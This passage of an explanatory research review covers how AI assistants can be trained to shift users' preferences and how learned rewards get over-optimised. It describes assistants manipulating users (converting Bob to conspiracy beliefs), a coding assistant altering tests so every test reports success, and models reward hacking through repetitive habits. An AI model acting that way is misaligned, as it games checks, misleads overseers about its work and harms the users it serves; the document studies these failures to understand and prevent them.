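Their framework, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), has these parts:

- S and A, the sets of states and of actions open to the assistant.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the user could be in.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the user's next cognitive state is θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step as a user with cognitive state θ would judge it.

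Here θ includes not only intent but anything about the user that affects how they judge an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if run then. Under this definition, θ can change merely because the user has eaten breakfast, and the framework doesn't distinguish deep changes from shallow ones.

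Each R_θ can score any step, including steps where the user has a different θ. The framework can therefore represent a person who has firm views today about how an assistant should treat them next year, when they may think differently.

A policy is optimal for a particular θ if it earns the highest total when R_θ scores every step. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the user could reach. In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The rewards are:

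| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both Natural Bob and Converted Bob, because Natural Bob wants the assistant to do nothing at every step, even if he has become a believer, while Converted Bob wants the theories at every step, even if he has stopped believing them.

The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She dislikes it when her AI trainer nudges her to exercise, but the nudge energises her, and once energised, she wants more nudges. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone but would at least consider letting it nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike.

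A developer can't avoid the problem by making θ part of the state and using one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues proved that an ordinary decision process can represent any DR-MDP in this way if its state also records the history. But the developer first has to decide how to score a whole sequence of steps, and that decision determines which version of the user's preferences counts.

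### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a policy of inaction, under which a user's θ would follow some course, perhaps a partly random one. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the courses θ might take. A training objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under that objective influences the user.

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers side effects, so an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if that behaviour happened to change the user. It also covers good influence, such as a tutor making a student enjoy algebra, which may be why the tutor was hired.

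The weak point is the baseline. A news feed has to show something, so "inaction" needs a definition. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the default, which they acknowledge was somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a default would be even harder for an assistant that someone uses all day.

### Which self does training serve?

Recommender systems often learn from clicks and viewing time, which users provide as they go. If training maximises the total, each step counts as the user judges it at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time* objective. For Bob, who starts in his natural state, the totals are:

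| Steps | Show theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

By the second step, influencing Bob has made up for its initial loss, but doing nothing still yields more reward. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that the numbers must be wrong. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a believer, his −100 should become more negative as the interaction gets longer, until converting him no longer gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two selves would keep adjusting their scores without end. Adding the scores also requires assuming that both selves use the same scale.

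A second example makes this assumption look worse. Suppose a user's present self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because the influenced self gives higher scores, the real-time objective favours influence even though both selves prefer inaction at every step.

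If a developer fits a reward model once and then uses it to train an assistant over long interactions, the assistant is scored by the user's initial preferences, even if those preferences later change. This might seem to remove any reason for the assistant to change the user, since later changes do not affect the score.

Carroll and colleagues show otherwise with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets started. If his assistant motivates him, he becomes a poet and finds that he dislikes the life, which he scores at −10 per step. The initial Derek would still approve of every step, so the best policy under his reward function is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him. That policy satisfies his original preference by turning him into someone who rejects it and who scores 100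 steps as a poet at a total of −1,000.

Retrospective ratings depend only on the preferences a user holds at the end. A rater who compares two finished responses, or gives a conversation a thumbs-up when it ends, judges all of it by those preferences, and earlier objections do not count. In Bob's case, influence scores higher than inaction even over a single step, because converted Bob scores it at 100 and natural Bob would score inaction at only 10. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring policy encourages him to write poetry until the last step and then stops, so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of years that he did not enjoy.

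Training methods correspond only approximately to selves. Language models are usually trained on human comparisons, which resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, but a one-step objective if each response does. The correspondence also assumes that the record of an interaction reveals the user's θ, that people change in similar ways, and that the training data cover the people who will use the system. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the judgements of different people at different moments and may not represent any particular person.

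Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the developer knows every R_θ and how θ changes, so none of these failures depends on errors in the reward model.

### Lock-in

If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer fits the reward model, the best policy under his initial reward is to keep showing them to him, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In a more ordinary case, a therapy chatbot is trained on the preferences of a user who approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

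An assistant can also cause lock-in by preventing new experiences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which people come to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who likes only delivering soups walks past the onions and decides to put one in a pot. This would help the team, but the player would also start to enjoy handling onions and become less interested in deliveries, which the initial reward favours. A robot that maximises the initial reward therefore has an incentive to block the player's way.

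Retraining the reward model every month may not solve the problem, because the new data come from a person whose preferences the assistant has already shaped. Once the assistant has converted Bob, he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied what happens when the assistant updates its model of the user continuously. In their mathematical model, V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would suit the user's current circumstances, which slowly drift. Leaving out other people and random variation, each step changes V and M as follows:

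change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, λ is how quickly the assistant updates, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate. Since that estimate comes from the user's past, the pull is backwards. If E drifts at a constant speed, the user eventually trails it by

(α + λ) / (λw) steps

With w = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

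| Assistant | User's lag behind circumstances | Assistant's lag behind user |
|---|---|---|
| No pull on the user (α = 0) | 20 steps | – |
| α = 0.1, slow updates (λ = 0.1) | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| α = 0.1, faster updates (λ = 0.5) | 24 steps | 2 steps |

Faster updating removes most of the extra lag. The assistant's error about the user is also a poor measure of the harm. With slow updates, its estimate is only 10 steps out of date, but the assistant has added 20 steps to the user's own lag.

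In the simulations, people use the assistant more when its estimate matches their values. This can produce what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which the user keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree, even as both become outdated. After a sudden large change in circumstances, simulated users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly out of date and kept using their assistants heavily.

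The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values and that adapting to circumstances is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems shifted people's opinions, but these do not show that the shift is usually towards views people used to hold. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. If everyone around Bob became a conspiracy theorist, an assistant that slowed his adaptation would help him.

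### How far ahead should the assistant look?

One response to influence incentives is to shorten the horizon, so that the assistant gains nothing from what the user will want later. Researchers had disagreed about whether this works, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It lets the assistant learn forms of influence that take many steps. It can also make influence worthwhile by allowing more time to recover an initial loss. But it can also bring in later losses that a shorter horizon would leave out.

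All three can appear in one case. Suppose an assistant either influences a user throughout or never does. Never doing so earns 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work and costs 10 at each of them. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, losing 1 per step as the effect wears off and eventually becomes harmful. With a horizon of one step, the assistant cannot change the user at all. The totals for longer horizons are:

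| Horizon | Influence | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the user, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove that incentive.

Carroll and colleagues also proved a theorem about the second effect. It applies to the real-time objective when the number of states and actions is finite, nothing happens by chance, and the user has two possible reward functions. The user starts with the first, and a particular action in a situation the assistant can reach switches them permanently to the second. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it. Then every optimal policy influences the user once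 the horizon is long enough, because reaching the switch loses a fixed amount of reward while the advantage keeps growing. If the switch loses 50 units of reward and gains only 0.1 per step, influence yields more total reward after 500 steps.

The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad, and it does not cover Bob exactly, because he can recover. It also requires the advantage to last, which clickbait's does not. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that counts only the next click will serve clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a recommender with a longer horizon could also learn to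 form addictive habits in users, which takes time.

A developer may not know how long the horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation separately, by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the session. That prediction depends on what the system will recommend next, so a developer who repeatedly retrains on new logs is carrying out a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate and conditions are stable, the procedure converges on the policy that is best for the whole session. By the same reasoning, a company that retrained a coding assistant every few hours to predict which edits keep people subscribed would be training it to optimize over months, even if the assistant chose each edit separately.

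### Eight objectives compared

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues looked for a better objective. They compared eight. The middle columns of this table give the best policy under each objective for Bob, starting in his natural state with at least three steps to go, and for Derek:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Favours turning users into people who give higher scores |
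| Final | The self at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The self at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Lock-in, and perhaps lasting unhappiness |
| Natural shifts | The selves the user would have had without the assistant | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Rules out help to develop beyond those selves, and can still favour influence |
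| Constrained real-time | The self at that step, but the assistant may not alter how the user changes | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows nothing useful |
| Myopic | The self at that step, with a horizon of one | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One self that the developer selects | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | The developer has to justify the selection |
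| ParetoUD | Every self the user could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which a policy has if

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every reachable θ

A policy passes if no version of the user would rather the assistant had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

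Whenever the assistant shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total is 110 lower than under inaction, so only inaction passes the test. The test can allow influence in other cases. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career, but the test does not determine which.

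Unanimous approval does not guarantee good treatment, however. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he scores this shortfall at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes the test because every self he could reach considers it at least as good as inaction. Yet the anxious Charlie scores his situation at −5. The test compares how the selves judge the result but does not account for how the assistant obtained it.

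Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that a neat solution may not exist. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but they are tiny problems with invented rewards, so they don't show how often it would fail in practice. A developer building a tutor for one exam can reasonably choose to serve the student's wish to pass. The choice is hardest for a general assistant, which will meet cases like Bob's and Diana's under the same objective. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves, just as societies hold elections although no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement.

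### Which changes are legitimate?

Philosophers met a version of this problem in debates over nudges, the small changes that governments make to how they present choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) takes up an objection to this test. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed, as Bob would after his conversion.

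According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew suggests the stronger condition that people should approve both before and after their preferences change, and unambiguous desirability extends this condition to policies with many steps. The condition protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired.

Pettigrew has also proposed that people who face choices that will change them should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Compared with inaction, influence leaves natural Bob 110 per step worse off and converted Bob 200 better off. Leaving him alone therefore has the higher average only if natural Bob gets more than 200/310, or about 65%, of the weight, so with equal weights the assistant would convert him. Because Diana's numbers are identical, the developer would need different weights to reach a different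 answer for her, and would have to base them on some view about what is wrong with Bob's change.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers part of an answer by separating learning from genuine changes of value. If Diana wants more nudges because she has discovered that exercise makes her feel better, her later self is better informed and deserves more weight. Bob's earlier self is better informed if he wants more conspiracy theories because he has come to believe false things. This is a reason to treat the two differently even though their rewards are the same. The distinction does not help when neither self knows more. The beginner who stops caring about learning to program may have simply drifted, and the paper points out that preferences formed by drift or by choice are no more rational than the ones they replaced.

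*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that an AI system can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes of value or by preventing legitimate ones. The second error counts against the initial objective, which seems modest but can hold people back. How far the person directs a change is a plausible test of its legitimacy, but this test alone does not tell the assistant which of Alice's requests to follow, because she freely made her rule about fast food and may be just as free when she asks to break it.

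People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for research on these preferences, and on the line between permissible change and manipulation, in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The beginner could tell the coding assistant at the outset, "I want to need you less each month." That would give the assistant direct evidence about which later requests to question. The DR-MDP doesn't represent such a wish separately, because its reward functions score actions and their results rather than the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations.

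Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the DR-MDP and try to put such wishes into it. They object that unambiguous desirability will usually recommend inaction, and that influence is normal and unavoidable in any case. Taylor's example shows that the test is not always so restrictive, but their broader complaint is fair for a product that people use every day. They propose maximising an estimate of the user's well-being subject to limits on how the assistant may change the user. Two of these are:

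- *Inner coherence.* The assistant may not create too much conflict between a user's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The user should not reject the course of events when looking back from the end.

Neither limit protects Bob, because a fully converted Bob endorses what happened and may have no inner conflict. Reflective endorsement, as Kanwal and Tran define it, lets the final self judge the change, so it has the same weakness as the final objective. The protection has to come from their other aims, which are to keep users' beliefs grounded in evidence, limit the assistant's influence and preserve users' power to act. These aims are sensible, but Kanwal and Tran only sketch them. A developer would still need a way to measure each quantity and a reason for where to set each limit.

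### Evidence from real people

Little of this work has used data about people whose preferences an assistant might be changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at a simpler question, how to train an AI on moral judgements that shift over time. It points out that a gradual shift may be random variation or may show someone working out what they think. Developers should give more weight to later answers if the person is forming a considered view, and use methods that resist noise if the variation is random. To choose, they have to know why the answers changed, which the answers alone may not reveal.

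Researchers have more evidence that AI systems can influence people. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) described language models that, after training on thumbs-up ratings, behaved manipulatively towards a few users. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presented work by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. In studies that followed people over time, some participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Participants became most attached to systems that acted moderately eager to form a relationship.

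This pattern complicates the idea of serving the user's momentary self. Measured reward would rise if a company tracked how often people returned, but fall if it asked how much they had enjoyed each conversation. To find out whether the assistant had changed what these people wanted, researchers would also need to know how their desire for companionship would have developed without it.

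## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard and over many steps?

Bob's and Derek's assistants went wrong even though their developers knew every reward exactly. A learned reward also contains errors, which can harm a user whose preferences never change. The amount of harm depends on the horizon and on *optimisation pressure*, which is how far training moves the policy towards high proxy reward. A developer can vary the two separately. For example, generating 60,000 answers to one question and keeping the highest-scoring one applies a lot of pressure over a horizon of a single response. If the developer instead makes a few small updates to a coding assistant, using the results of hundred-step sessions, the pressure is low and the horizon is long.

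### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised harder against a learned one. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies using either *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model generates n responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

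Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the final policy and the starting one. The true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both values differ between methods.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.1d². Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, so it peaks at d = 5 with a true reward of 2.5. By d = 10 the true reward is back to zero. This table adds a reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4:

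| d | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 12 | −2.40 | 0.07 |

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two. The second curve's gentler fall therefore does not mean that reinforcement learning is safer. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score.

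These values of α and β were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. It tested whether the formula could predict new results, because the researchers had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000.

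Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation for modern systems, where strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator has rarely seen. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for the true reward and 1 for the noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 points of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall.

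Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same d. The curves leave out errors caused by the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

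### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Adding a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

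Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, so K = d². If the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of N random responses is better than average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so nobody can use them to pick the best of a larger set. While K is small, the gain grows with √K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K is well above log M, further divergence cannot raise the limit set by M and risks over-optimisation.

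Collecting more data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so the developer can allow about twice the divergence, but the largest possible gain rises by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward across their settings. A plain logarithm without the square root fit almost as well in many settings, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

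### Why a long horizon can be harmless

It may seem that small errors in a reward must build up over a long task. They do, but so does the reward. Suppose the learned reward is never more than ε away from the true one, in any state and for any action. For a fixed policy, the errors over a session can then add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses this step for rewards learned from preferences.

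Now compare the policy that is best under the learned reward with the one that is truly best. The learned reward can underrate the truly best policy by up to ε/(1 − γ) and overrate the other by the same amount. Choosing by the learned reward therefore loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

of true return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the most that any policy could earn is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a share 2ε of that maximum. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the assistant loses at most 1 out of 10. With γ = 0.99, it loses at most 10 out of 100. The share is 10% in both cases, and a longer horizon does not increase it.

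### Rare states that a planner can reach

That guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere, but training only makes it small on average over the states in the data. A policy that plans ahead can look for a state where the error is large, go there and stay.

Suppose a coding assistant earns 0.5 per step for ordinary work, and the reward model scores this work exactly right. The assistant could instead spend three steps, with no reward, altering the test program so that every test reports success. From then on the reward model gives 1 per step, while the true reward is 0. If states like this make up one step in 10,000 of the training data, the average error is 0.0001, which looks excellent. Without discounting, the totals are:

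| Horizon | Proxy reward, ordinary work | Proxy reward, tampering | True reward, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 97 | 0 |

With a horizon of seven steps or more, the assistant does best by tampering. Over 100 steps, the user gets nothing instead of 50. The earlier guarantee still holds, but the largest error is now 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the loss.

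Fluri and colleagues gave a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For any set of training conditions, a low enough average error guarantees low regret compared with the best possible policy. But whatever level of error a developer accepts, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to high regret. In the example, the developer would need an average error below 0.0001 to rule out the tampering, and could not tell this from the average alone.

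They also found that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The horizon helps to explain why. Suppose the reference policy would take each of the three tampering steps with a probability of 1 in 100. A policy that always takes them, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of 3 × ln 100, or about 13.8, over the whole session. With τ = 1, this penalty outweighs the extra proxy reward in sessions of up to 33 steps. In longer sessions, tampering scores higher under the penalised objective, because the extra proxy reward grows with the length of the session while the penalty stays the same.

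In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, such as a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and passed tests. An agent that acts at random would probably never get a code change accepted, so it could do little damage. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent would do catastrophically worse than the random one, because it would find extreme outcomes that the reward wrongly scores highly. Preventing this through the reward alone would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce something valuable. The theorem assumes the agent knows its environment and maximises the reward perfectly, which no trained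 assistant does.

### Two hundred steps of counselling and fiction

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two open-ended tasks of the kind for which developers still need preference models. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the model wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored them. Each run lasted 200 training steps, with 512 responses per step.

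Since nobody can observe the true reward, the researchers tracked quality with outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. If the reward-model score rose while a benchmark score fell, they counted it as a sign of reward hacking.

In both tasks, the reward model's own scores rose throughout, but the task scores fell. The counselling score reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

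The responses had become repetitive. Almost no counselling replies opened with "Okay" at the start of training, but about 60% did by the end. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some of the patterns spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

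A single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm, and a rater comparing two replies could reasonably prefer it. The reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot penalise an opening for appearing everywhere. Other faults were more serious. One client said that meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream had made them smile. The model trained only on the reward model generated a question about what she had been like "on that first date."

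### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the reward while training continued, with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the responses that training is about to reinforce, and writes at most one new penalty, such as "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn." A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. The reward becomes

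reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A counselling reply that scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks several questions at once would drop to 0.4, below a plainer reply that scores 0.9. Dynalize removes a habit's penalty from the list when none of the sampled responses shows that habit any more.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Average reward-model score, late in training |
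|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties led to better results but lower reward-model scores. They did not stop the decline completely, since both runs still ended slightly below their best. Dynalize can also penalise a habit only after it appears. Replies opening with "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty explicitly covered them.

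The same language model wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. The researchers had two other models judge the same conversations, and Dynalize's advantage late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with the original. A harder problem is that one of MindEval's five criteria covers formulaic and repetitive language, which is much of what the penalties targeted. That criterion improved by 1.14 points and accounts for about half of the overall improvement. The other four improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, which suggests that the counselling itself also got better, although no human clinicians rated it.

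Baldo and colleagues then tested two changes that might have made the penalties unnecessary. One was to train on longer conversations, in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward was the average of their scores. This did not prevent the hacking, although a reward model that could see three earlier replies opening with "Okay" might have marked down a fourth. MindEval scores rose and then declined as before, while with penalties they stayed high.

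The other change was to retrain the reward model on examples of the bad habits that Dynalize had found. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of responses, one good and one showing a bad habit, to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained model got 78.6% of its test comparisons right, compared with 78.5% for the original. A policy trained on the new model still hacked it, mostly through different habits. Penalties again improved the result.

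This is the closest experimental parallel to Fluri and colleagues' theorem. Accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal the mistakes a policy would find by searching for high scores. The result is less conclusive about retraining in general, because the researchers tried it only once. They also picked the good responses partly by their high scores under the original reward model, so the new data could have passed on some of that model's mistakes.

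### Rewarding the whole conversation

A reward can also fail by judging each response alone. If a user asks for help with an article, a polished introduction earns more than a question about the intended tone, even when the question would lead to a better article. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on a reward for the conversation that each response leads to:

reward for a response = average, over simulated continuations, of [task success − length penalty + engagement]

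To calculate the reward, a language model simulates the user and the conversation continues for a few more turns. Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a known solution, such as a target article or a correct answer. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one reported case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model first asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. Both responses scored zero on task success alone, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When the reward included two or three further turns, the question scored much higher because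 the user's answer led to correct code.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions. The last column gives the version that continued to learn from new simulated conversations by direct preference optimisation:

| Task | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
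| Coding (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline result is an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance over the better of the two comparison models. The absolute gains were about 2 to 4 points, and the model still failed most of the coding and mathematics tasks.

In a study of 201 people writing blog posts, personal statements or creative pieces, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Later in the conversation, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of the trained model rose. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

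The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test of questions about a text, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. This reward should encourage useless questions less than the one used for Cursor's Composer did, since they lengthen the conversation without improving the result. The engagement score may partly offset this if the judge counts any question as good collaboration.

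CollabLLM had a much better measure of success than the longer conversations in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. Every simulated user in CollabLLM had a target article, a set of tests or a correct answer, whereas the counselling reward was an average of scores from the same flawed preference model. Looking further ahead can stop an assistant from sacrificing a good result for a pleasing next reply, but it cannot correct a mistaken idea of a good result. Wu and colleagues chose two further turns as a compromise between performance and cost. A much longer window would also give the assistant time to change what a real user wants, which their simulations could not detect because the simulated users' goals were fixed.

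### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

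Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. The model trained only on the counselling reward would have kept its score of 3.69 if training had ended at the peak. But developers cannot see the true reward, and the outside benchmarks that showed the peak are also proxies. The rule from Aouad and colleagues offers some guidance by basing the allowed divergence on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the developer must still work out the constant.

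Distance is also a crude measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and that a very small change in the right place can substantially alter its behaviour. By this measure, a coding assistant barely changes if it adds one unrequested command to delete a folder in otherwise ordinary sessions.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of training instead of the distance. They first train a model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. Later updates can move the weights only along those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole they had deliberately planted. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at about 0.51 and fell to zero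 after two passes through the data. With the restriction, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53. The restriction requires clean examples of the task, which open-ended assistance rarely provides, and a very tight restriction limits what the model can learn. The study used a single small model, and Deng and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

### Asking several reward models

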